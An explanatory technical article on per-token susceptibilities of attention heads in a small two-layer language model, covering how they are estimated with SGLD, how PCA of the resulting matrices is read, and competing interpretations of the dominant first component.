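# Low-dimensional structure in per-token susceptibility matrices of language models

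## How a network's response to one token in context is measured

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Training adjusts its millions or billions of numerical weights, but the people who train it do not choose what any particular part of the network will do. Interpretability research tries to work that out afterwards. One standard approach, called ablation, is to switch off a part of the network and see which predictions get worse. Measuring susceptibilities is similar but gentler. The researcher makes many small random changes to the weights of one part and checks whether the model's performance on text in general and its performance on one particular next word change together.

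In physics, a material's magnetic susceptibility is the rate at which its magnetisation grows in a weak field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Timaeus, adapted the idea to language models in *Structural Inference*. Each pairing of a model part with a next word has its own susceptibility, so even a modest sample of text yields a very large table. A few directions account for nearly all of the table's variance, and Baker and colleagues link them to word boundaries, copying of earlier text and, more tentatively, bracket matching. The main question about the method is how well the evidence supports those links, and answering it requires knowing exactly what the susceptibilities measure.

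### The model and its attention heads

Language models read text as tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary. Write x for a context (a sequence of tokens) and y for the token that follows it; together they make up a token in context, xy. If p(y|x,w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to y after x, then the loss on that token in context is

ℓ_xy(w) = −log p(y|x,w).

The loss is 0.69 when the model gives the true next token a probability of 1/2, and 3.0 when the probability is 1/20. Training lowers L(w), the average of this loss over the training text. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some step during training.

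Most of what is known about per-token susceptibilities comes from one small network, which Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained for *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), a study of how structure forms in stages. The network has about 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads each. At each position in the text, an attention head spreads its attention over the current token and the earlier ones, and adds a mixture of information from those positions to the vector that the network keeps for the current position. Larger language models alternate attention with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. Hoogland and colleagues left out MLPs so that they could compare their results with earlier studies of the same attention-only architecture.

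The vocabulary is also small, with 5,000 tokens cut down from the 50,000 of OpenAI's GPT-2. As a result, many words are split into pieces ("wavelength" becomes "wa", "vel" and "ength"), and many spaces are separate tokens. Training ran for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a public collection of web pages, scientific papers, legal opinions, code and other text. Results for the end of training use the checkpoint at step 49,900. Three other networks have the same design and data but different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. Researchers call each run a seed, and the head numbers below refer to the first seed.

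Head l:h is head h of layer l, with both counted from zero, so 1:6 is head 6 of the second layer. Earlier work had assigned every head a role without using susceptibilities. Hoogland and colleagues used attention patterns to identify 0:1 and 0:4 as previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, and 1:6 and 1:7 as induction heads, which complete repetitions. Suppose the pair uv occurred earlier in the text and u has just appeared again. A previous-token head has already stored, at the position of the earlier v, the information that u came before it. The induction head uses that information to find the earlier v and raises the probability that v comes next. These two kinds of head form the induction circuit. Baker and colleagues also include a fifth head, the current-token head 0:5, which attends to the current token.

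The other eleven heads are called multigram heads, after multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that may have gaps in them. They are 1:0 to 1:5 in the second layer and 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6 and 0:7 in the first. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) classified the heads in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They replaced each head's output with its average, picked out the 1,000 tokens in context whose loss rose most, and tested these against templates in a fixed order: induction patterns, matching brackets, sequences with gaps, sequences without gaps. They labelled each head by the template that explained the most tokens, even if it explained only 30 per cent of them, and then inspected the tokens by hand. Three of the eleven heads (0:7, 1:3 and 1:5) lean towards brackets and similar pairs, such as "neither" and "nor".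 "Multigram" is otherwise a loose label, because it covers every head that fits none of the other types.

### A response read off from fluctuations

We want to know which heads a slight increase in the frequency of xy in the training text would affect, and in which direction. Retraining the network once for every token in a large sample is infeasible. Retraining can be avoided by using a result from statistical physics, that a system's response to a small push equals a covariance between two of its quantities as it fluctuates without the push.

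Elliott and Murfet (2026) illustrate this with a simulated magnet in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, a primer on the theory. The magnet is a 20 by 20 grid of spins, each pointing up or down and tending to align with its neighbours. A wall with a gap one site wide divides the grid into left and right halves. They drew 20,000 snapshots at each of a range of temperatures and computed the covariance of one spin in the left half with the total of each half. At a moderate temperature, the covariance with the left half was more than 25 times the covariance with the right, which was enough to tell which side of the wall the spin was on. Near the critical temperature, where distant spins begin to move together, the ratio fell towards 1 and the covariances barely showed the wall. A covariance can therefore reveal internal structure, but how much it reveals depends on how strongly the system fluctuates.

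For a neural network, the snapshots are settings of the weights close to the trained ones. Call the trained weights w₀. The local posterior gives a setting w the probability

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w₀‖² ).

The L(w) term penalises settings that predict text badly, and the γ term penalises settings far from w₀. The name "posterior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means the distribution over parameters that remains plausible after seeing n data points. β is an inverse temperature, as in the magnet. The experimenter chooses nβ and γ, which Baker and colleagues set to 30 and 300. With those values, a setting whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's at the same distance from w₀ is about twenty times less likely, and the distance term alone would keep a typical weight within roughly 0.06 of its trained value. As Elliott and Murfet acknowledge, w₀ is just the point where training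 stopped, although the theory assumes it is a local minimum of the loss.

The next ingredient is a quantity that belongs to one component C, here always an attention head. Split the weights w into v, those of the head, and u, all the rest. The component observable is

φ_C(w) = δ(u − u₀) [L(w) − L(w₀)].

The delta function δ restricts the measurement to settings where all weights outside the head keep their trained values u₀. The measured quantity is then the excess loss, which is how much worse the model predicts text in general when only this head's weights change.

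Baker and colleagues then define the per-token susceptibility of head C for the token in context xy as

χ_xy(C) = −Cov[ φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w) ],

where the covariance runs over the random settings of the weights. The second quantity in the brackets is the loss on xy relative to the average loss.

This covariance is the response to upweighting xy. If a share 1 − h of the data is the original text and a share h is only xy, the average loss L becomes L + h(ℓ_xy − L). Up to a normalising constant, this change multiplies the local posterior probability of each setting w by exp(−nβh(ℓ_xy(w) − L(w))), so settings that do relatively well on xy gain probability. When h is tiny, that factor is close to 1 − nβh(ℓ_xy − L), so the average of φ_C shifts by −nβh times its covariance with ℓ_xy − L. Dividing the shift by nβh gives χ. Physicists call this equality the fluctuation–dissipation theorem.

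Since ℓ_xy − L averages to zero over the data, so does χ for any given head. The response to a broader change in the data, such as a shift towards legal text, is the average of the per-token values over that text. However, the derivation describes only how the local posterior around one checkpoint responds. The theorem does not guarantee that a network retrained from scratch on the altered data would change in the same way.

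### Drawing the samples

Nobody can compute these averages exactly for 3 million weights. Baker and colleagues estimate them with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent. From its current weights v, the head moves to

v − (ε/2) [ nβ ∇L_m(v) + γ(v − v₀) ] + noise,

where L_m is the loss on a small random batch of text, ∇L_m its gradient, v₀ the head's trained weights and ε the step size, 0.001 in these experiments. The gradient pulls the weights towards low loss, the term with γ acts as a tether to the trained values, and the Gaussian noise, with variance ε, keeps them wandering. After enough steps the positions that the head visits should approximate draws from the local posterior.

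The researchers estimated the per-token values by running 4 separate chains of 100 draws each, with a batch size of 16. At every draw they evaluated the overall loss and the loss on each token in the sample, so they could use the same 400 draws for every token. However, each head needs its own chains, so the method requires a lot of compute. The per-token runs used sixteen A100 GPUs for 50 hours each. The full estimator also takes one of its averages from another set of chains in which all the weights vary, which is relevant to the first principal component.

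In a companion paper, Elliott and Murfet (2026) prove that the estimators are consistent and asymptotically unbiased, so the estimates approach the true susceptibilities as the number of data points grows. But the proof applies in the limit where nβ grows without bound, and the experiments hold nβ at 30. The proof also concerns exact averages over the posterior, which 400 draws from SGLD only approximate. Baker and colleagues name the quality of the sampling as their main limitation. Successive draws resemble one another, averaging over several chains only partly corrects this, and the effect of the settings on the estimates "remains poorly understood".

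### A worked example, and how to read the sign

A toy calculation with four draws and a single chain shows where the sign comes from. Suppose φ_C, the excess loss of some head, rises steadily over the four draws, while token A gets harder to predict relative to the average and token B gets easier.

| Draw | Excess loss of the head | Relative loss, token A | Relative loss, token B |
|---|---|---|---|
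| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The covariance is the mean of the products minus the product of the means. For token A, the products are 0, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.24, with a mean of 0.10. Subtracting 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 leaves a covariance of 0.025, so the susceptibility is −0.025 because of the minus sign in its definition. For token B, the products are 0.06, 0.08, 0.06 and 0, with a mean of 0.05, so the covariance is −0.025 and the susceptibility is +0.025.

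When the head gets worse at its job, the model predicts token A less well, which suggests that the head was helping to predict A. Baker and colleagues say that a head with a negative susceptibility *expresses* the continuation. The same damage improves the prediction of token B, which suggests that the head was making B less likely. They say that a head with a positive susceptibility *suppresses* the continuation. The head might do this by favouring some other continuation or by lowering the probability of this one directly. The convention is easy to get backwards because a minus sign stands for support, and because Baker and colleagues print their table of signs beside a covariance that lacks the leading minus. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to χ itself, which agrees with the reasoning in both papers.

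A positive susceptibility does not always mean that the head suppresses the continuation, because the covariance uses the loss on xy *relative to the average*. Suppose a third token's loss rises by 0.05 from each draw to the next, while the average loss rises by 0.1. Damage to the head makes this token harder to predict, but its relative loss falls by 0.05 per draw, so its susceptibility is about +0.006. A positive value may therefore mean only that the continuation depends on the head less than most text does. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence other than the susceptibility.

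### Eight kinds of token

With sixteen heads, each token in context has sixteen susceptibilities. Describing what tokens with similar values have in common requires labels for them. Baker and colleagues organised their results around six patterns, and *Embryology of a Language Model* extends the list to eight. In the examples below, ␣ stands for a space inside a token and a dot separates neighbouring tokens.

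| Pattern | Definition | Example | Does the label depend on context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word start | A space followed by letters | ␣be, ␣The | No |
| Word part | Letters only, and not a word end | "th" in th·at | Yes, on the token after it |
| Word end | Letters only, followed by a space, a delimiter or a formatting token | "inate" in el·im·inate | Yes, on the token after it |
| Induction | The second v in uv … uv, where v is not a common successor of u | the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat" | Yes, on the earlier text |
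| Spacing | Nothing but whitespace characters | a space, a tab, one or two newlines | No |
| Delimiter | Brackets, alone or in combination | ) and ] and ); | No |
| Formatting | Punctuation and other marks that structure a document | a full stop, a comma, // | No |
| Numeric | Digits | 14, 2024 | No |

Some of these definitions are narrower than their names suggest. A short word that the vocabulary stores whole, with its leading space, counts as a word start, not a word end, because a word end may contain only letters. For induction, "not a common successor" means that v follows u in at most 5 per cent of cases, as estimated from samples of the Pile. Baker and colleagues also exclude pairs containing any token from a short list of very frequent ones. "The" is on that list, so the stock example about the cat illustrates the idea but does not strictly meet the rule. The labels can also overlap.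 A token such as ␣cat may both be a word start and complete an induction pattern, so the patterns' shares of a dataset can add up to more than 100 per cent.

Susceptibilities, like the labels, depend on context. Baker and colleagues found that the same token y can have a positive susceptibility after one context and a negative one after another, so the token's spelling alone cannot determine its susceptibilities.

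Whether y is a word end or a word part depends on the token after it, but the measurement doesn't use that token. The network receives only x when it predicts y, and the experimenter then looks up the probability it gave y and computes the loss. For example, "em" after "st" is a word part if "ed" follows and a word end if a space follows, but all sixteen susceptibilities are exactly the same in both cases, given the same earlier text and the same draws. Where word ends do separate from word parts in the data, the separation has to come from information in x and y, such as the fact that a piece like "ength" nearly always finishes a word.

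## From responses to a matrix and its principal components

For each token in context, the measurement gives sixteen numbers, one per head. Researchers put the numbers for many tokens into a matrix, with one row per token, and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the rows differ most. The sixteen columns are nearly copies of one another, and the differences between heads account for only a few per cent of the variance.

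### Building the matrix

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang and colleagues analyse a matrix with 260,000 rows and 16 columns. They took 20,000 tokens in context from each of 13 datasets, including GitHub code, patents, court opinions, biomedical papers, maths problems and emails from the energy company Enron. Baker and colleagues also took 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, but made a separate eight-column matrix for each layer.

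Every dataset supplies the same number of rows, so the mixture differs from that of the Pile. Text from a general web crawl, for example, makes up about 18 per cent of the Pile but only 7.7 per cent of the rows. A pattern common in maths problems therefore counts for more in the matrix than it would in a random sample of the Pile, and the shares of variance depend on this equal weighting. The rows are also not fully independent, because many come from the same stretch of text. Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for 160 stretches per dataset, each up to 1,023 tokens long, so a sample of 20,000 tokens from one dataset takes 125 from each stretch on average.

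Before applying PCA, both groups standardise the columns. They subtract each head's mean over all the rows and divide by its standard deviation. To see what the subtraction removes, write the susceptibility of a head as the sum of two terms:

χ_xy = −Cov[ φ, ℓ_xy ] + Cov[ φ, L ].

The second term is the same for every token, so subtracting the mean removes it. This leaves the head's covariance with the loss on xy, relative to its average over the sample. A standardised value of zero therefore means that the head responds to this token as it does to the average row, not that the head has no response. "Expression" and "suppression" are likewise relative to the average row.

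Baker and colleagues give totals for about 163,000 tokens of code that work out to a mean of +0.16 per token for head 0:0 and −0.40 for head 0:1. Standardising a matrix of code alone would erase this difference, but in the pooled matrix each head has a single mean across all 13 datasets, so an unusual response to code stays visible in the rows that come from code.

Dividing by the standard deviation prevents the heads with the largest susceptibilities from dominating the analysis. It also cancels any constant factor in a column, such as the arbitrary scale of the perturbation h. But it stretches a head's very weak responses to the same spread as the others, amplifying any sampling noise in them.

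Both steps act on each column separately, so they don't remove what the heads have in common. A token with high values in all sixteen columns still has high values in all of them afterwards. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) also subtract the mean of each row, but to find clusters of tokens in a larger model.

### Scores, loadings and signs

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the standardised matrix as a product of three matrices,

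X = U Σ Vᵀ.

Each column of V contains the loadings of one principal component, one number per head. The matching column of UΣ contains that component's scores, one number per token in context. Σ is diagonal, with the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on in decreasing order. The k-th principal component accounts for a share of the variance equal to σ_k² divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. PC1 is the direction along which the rows vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

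The squared loadings of a principal component add up to 1, so if sixteen heads have equal loadings, each loading is 0.25. A token one standard deviation above the mean in every head then scores 16 × 0.25 = 4. A token one standard deviation above the mean in eight heads and one below it in the other eight scores 0.

The overall sign of a principal component is arbitrary. Reversing all its loadings and all its scores leaves their product unchanged, and software may return either version. The sign of a loading therefore can't be interpreted without the sign of the score. The product of a head's loading and a token's score is the amount that the principal component contributes to that head's susceptibility for that token. A positive contribution points towards suppression, and a negative one towards expression. Anyone comparing two layers or two seeds has to make their signs consistent first.

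To describe a principal component in terms of text, Baker and colleagues take the tokens with the most extreme scores at each end and count how many follow each token pattern. They call the resulting percentages "data loadings", although they are not weights. Wang and colleagues calculate the percentages over the top 1 per cent of tokens at each end. The percentages describe the extremes well but give little information about where most tokens lie.

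### How the variance is divided

The table gives the percentage shares at the end of training. Baker and colleagues report three shares for each layer, and Wang and colleagues report six shares for the two layers together.

| Matrix | Columns | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 | PC4 | PC5 | PC6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 alone | 8 | 95.34 | 1.83 | 0.73 | – | – | – |
| Layer 1 alone | 8 | 99.14 | 0.39 | 0.11 | – | – | – |
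| Both layers | 16 | 95.19 | 2.62 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

If the sixteen heads responded independently of one another, each principal component would hold about 6 per cent. A simple calculation, which is not in either paper, translates the observed shares into correlations. Suppose that every pair of the H columns had the same correlation r. The correlation matrix would then have 1 on the diagonal and r everywhere else. Multiplying it by a vector of equal entries gives the same vector times 1 + (H − 1)r, which is the variance along that direction. The total variance of H standardised columns is H, so

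share of PC1 = (1 + (H − 1) r) / H.

With eight heads, a share of 99.14 per cent implies a correlation r of about 0.99, and 95.34 per cent implies about 0.95. With sixteen heads, 95.19 per cent also implies about 0.95. When r is 0.99, the value of one head in layer 1 predicts that of another with a typical error of 0.14 standard deviations. When r is 0.95, the typical error is 0.31. So one number per token, roughly its average across the heads, is enough to reconstruct most of the table. The calculation doesn't explain why the heads' values are correlated or show that the heads have the same function.

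The same arithmetic gives a rough average correlation of 0.93 between heads in different layers, since the average is 0.95 within layer 0, 0.99 within layer 1 and 0.95 overall. This assumes that the loadings on PC1 are close to equal and that the two papers' samples are comparable. Heads therefore correlate slightly less with heads in the other layer than with those in their own. That difference alone would give about 2 per cent of the variance to a direction that contrasts layer 0 with layer 1, which is most of the 2.62 per cent that PC2 accounts for in the joint matrix. A matrix for a single layer cannot contain this contrast, so the joint PC2 may differ from the PC2 of either layer.

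PC2 stands out from the later components. In the joint matrix, it explains more than half of the variance remaining after PC1, while the shares from PC3 onwards are all small and decline slowly. Wang and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious reason to plot PC3 rather than PC4, PC5 or PC6. Directions with such similar variances are also unstable, because a small change in the data can mix them.

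Directions that hold little of the variance can still separate groups of tokens. Wang and colleagues found that numeric tokens separate from the rest only along PC5, which holds 0.28 per cent of the variance. They also found that whitespace tokens that follow other whitespace form a distinct group in their UMAP map but merge with the main body in a plot of the first three principal components. They infer that the information separating this group lies in PC4 or beyond. Keeping only enough principal components to reach 98 per cent of the variance would lose the separation of both groups.

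The shares of variance also depend on what the rows represent. As a check on their main result, Baker and colleagues built another matrix with one row for each dataset at each of 29 checkpoints, where each entry is a head's susceptibility to the whole dataset. PC1 again loaded on all the heads, but it explained only 85.78 per cent of the variance, with 10.76 per cent for PC2 and 1.63 per cent for PC3. One likely reason is that positive and negative per-token values cancel when we average over a dataset. For head 0:0 on code, the positive values add up to 171,561 and the negative ones to −145,342, so most of the response cancels. If most of what cancels is common to all the heads, the differences between heads will account for a larger share of what remains. But this matrix also mixes checkpoints from throughout training, which could lower PC1's share by itself.

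### Modes of the data

PCA by itself only summarises a table. The reason to expect its directions to match patterns in text comes from a theory about the text itself. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) starts from q(y|x), the true probability that continuation y follows context x. It arranges these probabilities in a table with a column for each context of a given length and a row for each continuation, multiplies each column by the square root of the context's frequency, and applies SVD. This gives a list of modes, computed without any network. Each mode pairs a pattern over contexts with a pattern over continuations, and its singular value measures its strength.

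In the simplest case, y always follows the context x and never follows anything else. The pair xy is then a mode of its own, and the square of its singular value equals the probability of the pair. If y always follows each context in a set, and follows no others, the set and y together form a single mode. Real text has looser versions of these patterns. Using samples from the Pile, without weighting by frequency, Chen and Murfet found a mode with "to" as its main continuation and "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" among its contexts. Another mode links contexts such as "(ii" and "(v" to a closing bracket. Many of the modes involve newlines.

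Gordon and colleagues work through a small example in which a sentence has ended with a full stop and the next token is either a capitalised word or a newline. The numbers below are made up and assume three equally common contexts.

| Context | Probability of a capitalised word | Probability of a newline | Part from the average mode | Part from the contrast mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a paragraph | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | +0.4 and −0.4 |
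| End of a paragraph | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.4 and +0.4 |
| Unclear | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |

SVD finds two modes here. One contributes the average of the continuations in every context. The other contributes the contrast between a capitalised word and a newline, and matters only where the context favours one of them. The two parts add up to the original probabilities. Gordon and colleagues call the averaging mode, which is a pattern in text, "uniform". In a susceptibility matrix, the uniform mode is instead a direction in which all heads have nearly equal loadings.

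The link to susceptibilities takes two steps. First, the modes provide a coordinate system for any function of a context and a continuation, including the network's loss:

ℓ_xy(w) = Σ s_αβ(xy) Φ_αβ(w).

Here α selects a pattern over contexts and β a pattern over continuations. The coefficient s_αβ(xy), which Gordon and colleagues call a propensity, measures how strongly xy follows that pair of patterns, and Φ_αβ(w) is the corresponding part of the loss. Second, a covariance with a sum is the sum of the covariances, so for any given head

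χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) χ_αβ − constant,

where χ_αβ is the head's response to the pair of patterns. Standardising removes the constant along with the column mean. For all tokens and all heads at once, the equation becomes

X = CP,

where C is now a matrix and not a head. Each row of C lists the propensities of one token in context, which depend only on the text. Each column of P lists the responses of one head, which depend on the network. If the rows of the table are whole datasets, C describes how each dataset shifts the modes. In that version, which Baker and colleagues derive, the dataset may change what follows a given context but not how often the context occurs.

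In the full-stop example, a capitalised word in the middle of a paragraph and a newline at the end of one are different tokens after different contexts, but the contrast mode predicts both, and they have the same positive entry for it in C. The two unexpected continuations have negative entries, and both continuations of the unclear context have entries of zero. A head that responds strongly to the contrast mode would therefore tend to give the two expected continuations similar susceptibilities. More generally, the theory implies that tokens resemble each other in the matrix when they follow their contexts for similar reasons.

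Nobody can compute C or P directly, because that would require the true probabilities of all continuations in all contexts. Baker and colleagues propose to measure X instead and infer the modes from it. If the heads respond strongly to only a few modes, X will vary strongly along a few directions, and PCA may recover those modes.

### Why a principal component may not be a mode

Baker and colleagues claim only that PCA might recover linear combinations of the modes, or a coarser version of them. That caution is justified. With a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, next-token prediction can have up to 5,000 modes for contexts of any one length. The matrix C has a column for every pairing of a context pattern with a continuation pattern, which makes 25 million columns for single-token contexts and far more for longer ones. But X records the responses of only 16 heads, so many different modes must produce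 similar responses in the heads and cannot be distinguished using X alone.

The effective number of modes is probably smaller. Chen and Murfet prove that removing the weakest modes from the data barely changes the path of an SGLD chain if the network's gradients are insensitive to those modes. They argue that this condition is plausible because a network of limited size cannot memorise every rare pair, and because fine distinctions are hard to learn before coarse ones. The theorem does not establish how many modes remain, and nothing in it suggests a number as low as sixteen.

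A deeper problem is that the factorisation is not unique. For any invertible matrix R of the right size,

CP = (CR)(R⁻¹P),

so the same susceptibilities are consistent with endlessly many choices of patterns and responses. The derivation of X = CP would in fact have worked with any other complete set of coordinates in place of the modes. The equation is therefore no evidence that the network is organised around modes. PCA settles on one answer by requiring the loadings of different principal components to be perpendicular and their scores to be uncorrelated. These are convenient mathematical conditions, but neither the text nor the network has to satisfy them.

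PCA can mix separate patterns together, as an invented example shows. Suppose two equally strong patterns occur independently. The first moves head A by 1 unit and head B by 0.5, and the second moves head A by 0.5 and head B by 1. Each head then has a variance of 1.25, their covariance is 1, and their correlation is 0.8. PCA returns a PC1 with equal loadings that holds 90 per cent of the variance and a PC2 that contrasts the two heads and holds 10 per cent. PC1 is the sum of the two patterns and PC2 is their difference, so neither matches an original pattern. The 90 and 10 per cent shares also don't reflect the patterns' equal strength. A dominant PC1 with equal loadings can thus arise even when no single pattern affects all heads equally.

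The low dimension is partly a result of measuring so few things. A matrix with 16 columns has at most 16 principal components, however varied the text. The six listed for the joint matrix hold 99.2 per cent of the variance, but they are six out of a possible 16. The high correlation between heads is still a real finding, because 16 unrelated columns would have needed all 16 components to reach the same figure. But it concerns only one measurement on each head, the excess loss when that head's weights vary. Wang and colleagues point out that the same analysis is possible for other weights, such as those that turn tokens into vectors and back, and these extra columns might separate tokens to which the heads respond alike. Baker and colleagues do not expect PCA to be sufficient on its own for larger models, which learn more complex patterns.

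## The first component: a response shared by all heads

PC1 is a uniform mode, with nearly equal loadings on every head. If we choose its sign so that all the loadings are positive, tokens with high scores have positive values in nearly every head, and tokens with low scores have negative ones.

An explanation of PC1 has to cover both why the heads agree about most tokens and why particular kinds of token lie at its two ends. Baker and colleagues call PC1 "word segmentation", which is an explanation of the kinds of token at each end. The agreement between heads may have a different cause, and some of it could come from the formula used to estimate susceptibilities.

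### Which tokens lie at the two ends

Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibilities as broadly positive for word endings, induction patterns and right delimiters (closing brackets, alone or joined to other marks), and negative for word starts and spaces. The token "ength", the last piece of "wa·vel·ength", has one of the largest positive values in heads 0:2, 1:2, 1:4 and 1:7. The `://` of web addresses and the `="` of HTML are also among the most positive tokens for many heads. The most negative tokens include the plain space, "of", "is", "be" and the marker that separates documents.

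In a sample of about 163,000 tokens of code, some 43,000 are single spaces. Their susceptibilities in head 0:0 have a mean of −1.49 and a standard deviation of 0.52, so nearly all are negative. Their count multiplied by their mean is about 44 per cent of the head's total negative susceptibility on code. For head 0:1 the figure is about 40 per cent.

Both papers support their descriptions with percentages, which are easy to misread. Wang and colleagues report that 30.2 per cent of tokens at the negative end of PC1 are word starts, but this counts only the 1 per cent of negative-scoring tokens with the most negative scores. If about half of the 260,000 rows have negative scores, that is about 390 word starts among about 1,300 tokens.

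Interpreting that share requires knowing how common word starts are in general. A share of 30.2 per cent would be three times the chance rate if word starts made up 10 per cent of all rows, but about the chance rate if they made up 30 per cent. Both papers chart the frequency of each pattern in each dataset, but they don't adjust the percentages they report for the extremes. The adjustment can be large, since Baker and colleagues count single spaces as about 26 per cent of the tokens in code, 20 per cent in legal opinions and 10 per cent in posts from the forum Hacker News. Comparing the two ends of PC1 is safer than reading a single percentage, because a pattern has the same background frequency at both ends.

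Baker and colleagues also repeated the analysis on ten fresh draws of tokens, and the percentages and loadings changed little, so the result does not depend on which tokens they picked. The check doesn't cover errors in sampling the weights, because only the tokens varied.

The signs are harder to match to the UMAP map in *Embryology of a Language Model*. Wang and colleagues call the end of the map with positive PC1 the anterior. They place word starts towards the anterior, but a few paragraphs later they write that word starts have moved to the posterior. The second statement fits the average susceptibilities they cite for it and agrees with Baker and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also place delimiters near the posterior end, whereas Baker and colleagues report positive values for right delimiters. These two claims may be compatible, since the delimiter category on the map also includes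 opening brackets. In any case, the scores are a better guide to sign than positions on a non-linear map.

### Does every head suppress word endings?

Wang and colleagues interpret the signs to mean that the whole set of heads suppresses tokens with high PC1 scores. They suggest that a duality between expression and suppression may be fundamental to how neural networks compute, and compare it to excitation and inhibition in the brain.

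Part of this balance follows from the definition, which makes a head's susceptibilities average to zero over the training data. Text from a general web crawl resembles the training data as a whole, so its positive and negative totals had to be close in size. For head 0:0 they are 128,026 and −130,095, which Baker and colleagues compare to the near-exact cancellation of electric charge in ordinary matter. The definition does not require the totals to be so large, or the heads to agree on which tokens are positive.

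The literal reading also has a problem, because if all sixteen heads work against "ength" after "wavel", something else has to predict it. In a network without MLPs, the only other route from the text to the prediction is through the weights that turn the current token into a vector and the weights that turn vectors back into tokens. This direct route can learn which tokens commonly follow "vel", but it has no access to the "wa" before it. The literal reading could still be right if the direct route is overconfident and the heads are correcting it.

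A weaker reading is that word endings depend on each head less than the average token does. We cannot determine from the PC1 values which reading is right.

### Word segmentation and its rivals

Baker and colleagues chose their label because finding the boundaries between words in a continuous stream is one of the first problems for any language learner, including a human infant. Word starts and spaces have negative values and word endings have positive ones, so the main direction in the matrix appears to reflect what the network has learned about where words begin and end. Baker and colleagues say only that the pattern "seems to be associated with" that ability.

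The label fits the most common kinds of token well, but not induction patterns or closing brackets, because neither is defined by its place in a word. It also fits some word endings badly. In grant applications, "roid" in "th·y·roid" has one of the largest positive values in heads 1:3 and 1:5, while "ty" in "qual·i·ty" has one of the most negative values in the same heads, although both finish a word. Baker and colleagues warn that such extreme examples are not necessarily a good guide to what a head does, but these two show that finishing a word does not determine the sign.

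Segmentation also cannot be the original reason the heads agree, because they agreed before word starts and word endings had separated. PC1 already accounted for nearly all the variance early in training, when Wang and colleagues saw little sorting of tokens by pattern.

#### The tokeniser

If the vocabulary had more than 5,000 tokens, a word like "wavelength" might be a single token, with no ending to predict. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the tokeniser may substantially influence what the network learns, and that it partly explains the importance of spaces.

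The tokeniser also causes some whole words to be classed as word endings. When a space is a separate token, the "the" that follows it counts as a word ending because it consists only of letters and comes before another space. Wang and colleagues found that function words such as "the", "and" and "to" lie about halfway along the map, while true suffixes such as "ical" and "ify" lie nearer the positive end. PC1 may therefore have more to do with completing a word that has already begun than with reaching the end of a word.

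The tokeniser does not explain why one direction dominates. Gordon and colleagues measured 32 components of Pythia-14M, a public model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and PC1 explained 71 per cent of the variance. The formula for equally correlated columns gives a typical correlation between columns of about 0.70, which is lower than in the small network but still high. We cannot tell from the percentage alone whether word starts and word endings lie at the two ends of PC1 in that model too.

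#### Predictability

Many of the most positive tokens are almost fully predictable from context. After "http", the next token is very likely to be "://", and a pair of tokens that occurred earlier is likely to recur. Few words in a medical text begin with "thy", so the rest of the word is easy to guess, whereas "quali" could lead to "quality", "qualified" or "qualitative". Word starts are harder to guess, because a new word could be almost anything. Predictability would explain word endings, induction patterns and closing brackets together.

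The evidence counts against the simplest version of this interpretation, that PC1 measures how well the network predicts a token. If it did, susceptibilities should correlate with the loss on that token. Baker and colleagues report a very small correlation between the two for head 0:0, as they also do for the effects of ablation. Since the heads' values are nearly copies of one another, this result probably carries over to PC1. A small correlation doesn't rule out a nonlinear relationship, but it does mean that PC1 isn't just a measure of the loss.

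#### Position in the text

Susceptibilities tend to rise with the length of the context. Baker and colleagues averaged them by position in the text and found that the increase was steepest in the six multigram heads of the second layer, 1:0 to 1:5, from about the tenth token onwards. They are not sure of the full explanation, but they suggest that these heads suppress induction patterns, which become more common as the context grows and more pairs of tokens have already appeared.

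Conversely, induction patterns may score higher on PC1 at least partly because they come late in a text. An induction pattern needs an earlier occurrence to repeat, so it cannot appear at the very start and becomes more likely further in. If susceptibilities rise with position for some other reason, that alone will raise the scores of induction patterns. Baker and colleagues compared the induction tokens in patent texts with all the tokens in those texts, and found that the values of the multigram heads shifted upwards. That comparison does not separate the two explanations, because it does not match the tokens by position.

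Position is a poor explanation for the contrast between word starts and word endings, because the two alternate throughout a text. At most, it can explain where induction patterns fall on PC1 and some of the spread within each kind of token.

### One token with two typical values

All of these accounts assume that PC1 responds to more than the token's identity. Baker and colleagues found that the susceptibilities of some tokens form two separate peaks. This is evidence against the alternative, in which each token has its own typical value and PC1 does little more than rank the vocabulary by that value.

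| Token and head | Text | Positive peak | The other peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to", head 0:0 | Scientific papers with LaTeX | "to" as an ordinary word | "to" inside a command, as in N \to \infty (negative) |
| "/", head 1:7 | Hacker News posts | Slashes in web addresses | "Either/or" constructions, such as "saving/committing" (negative) |
| "/", head 1:7 | Enron emails | Slashes in web addresses | Slashes in names and dates, such as 11/09/2000 (negative but closer to zero, and much more frequent) |

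For these tokens at least, a list of the vocabulary would fail.

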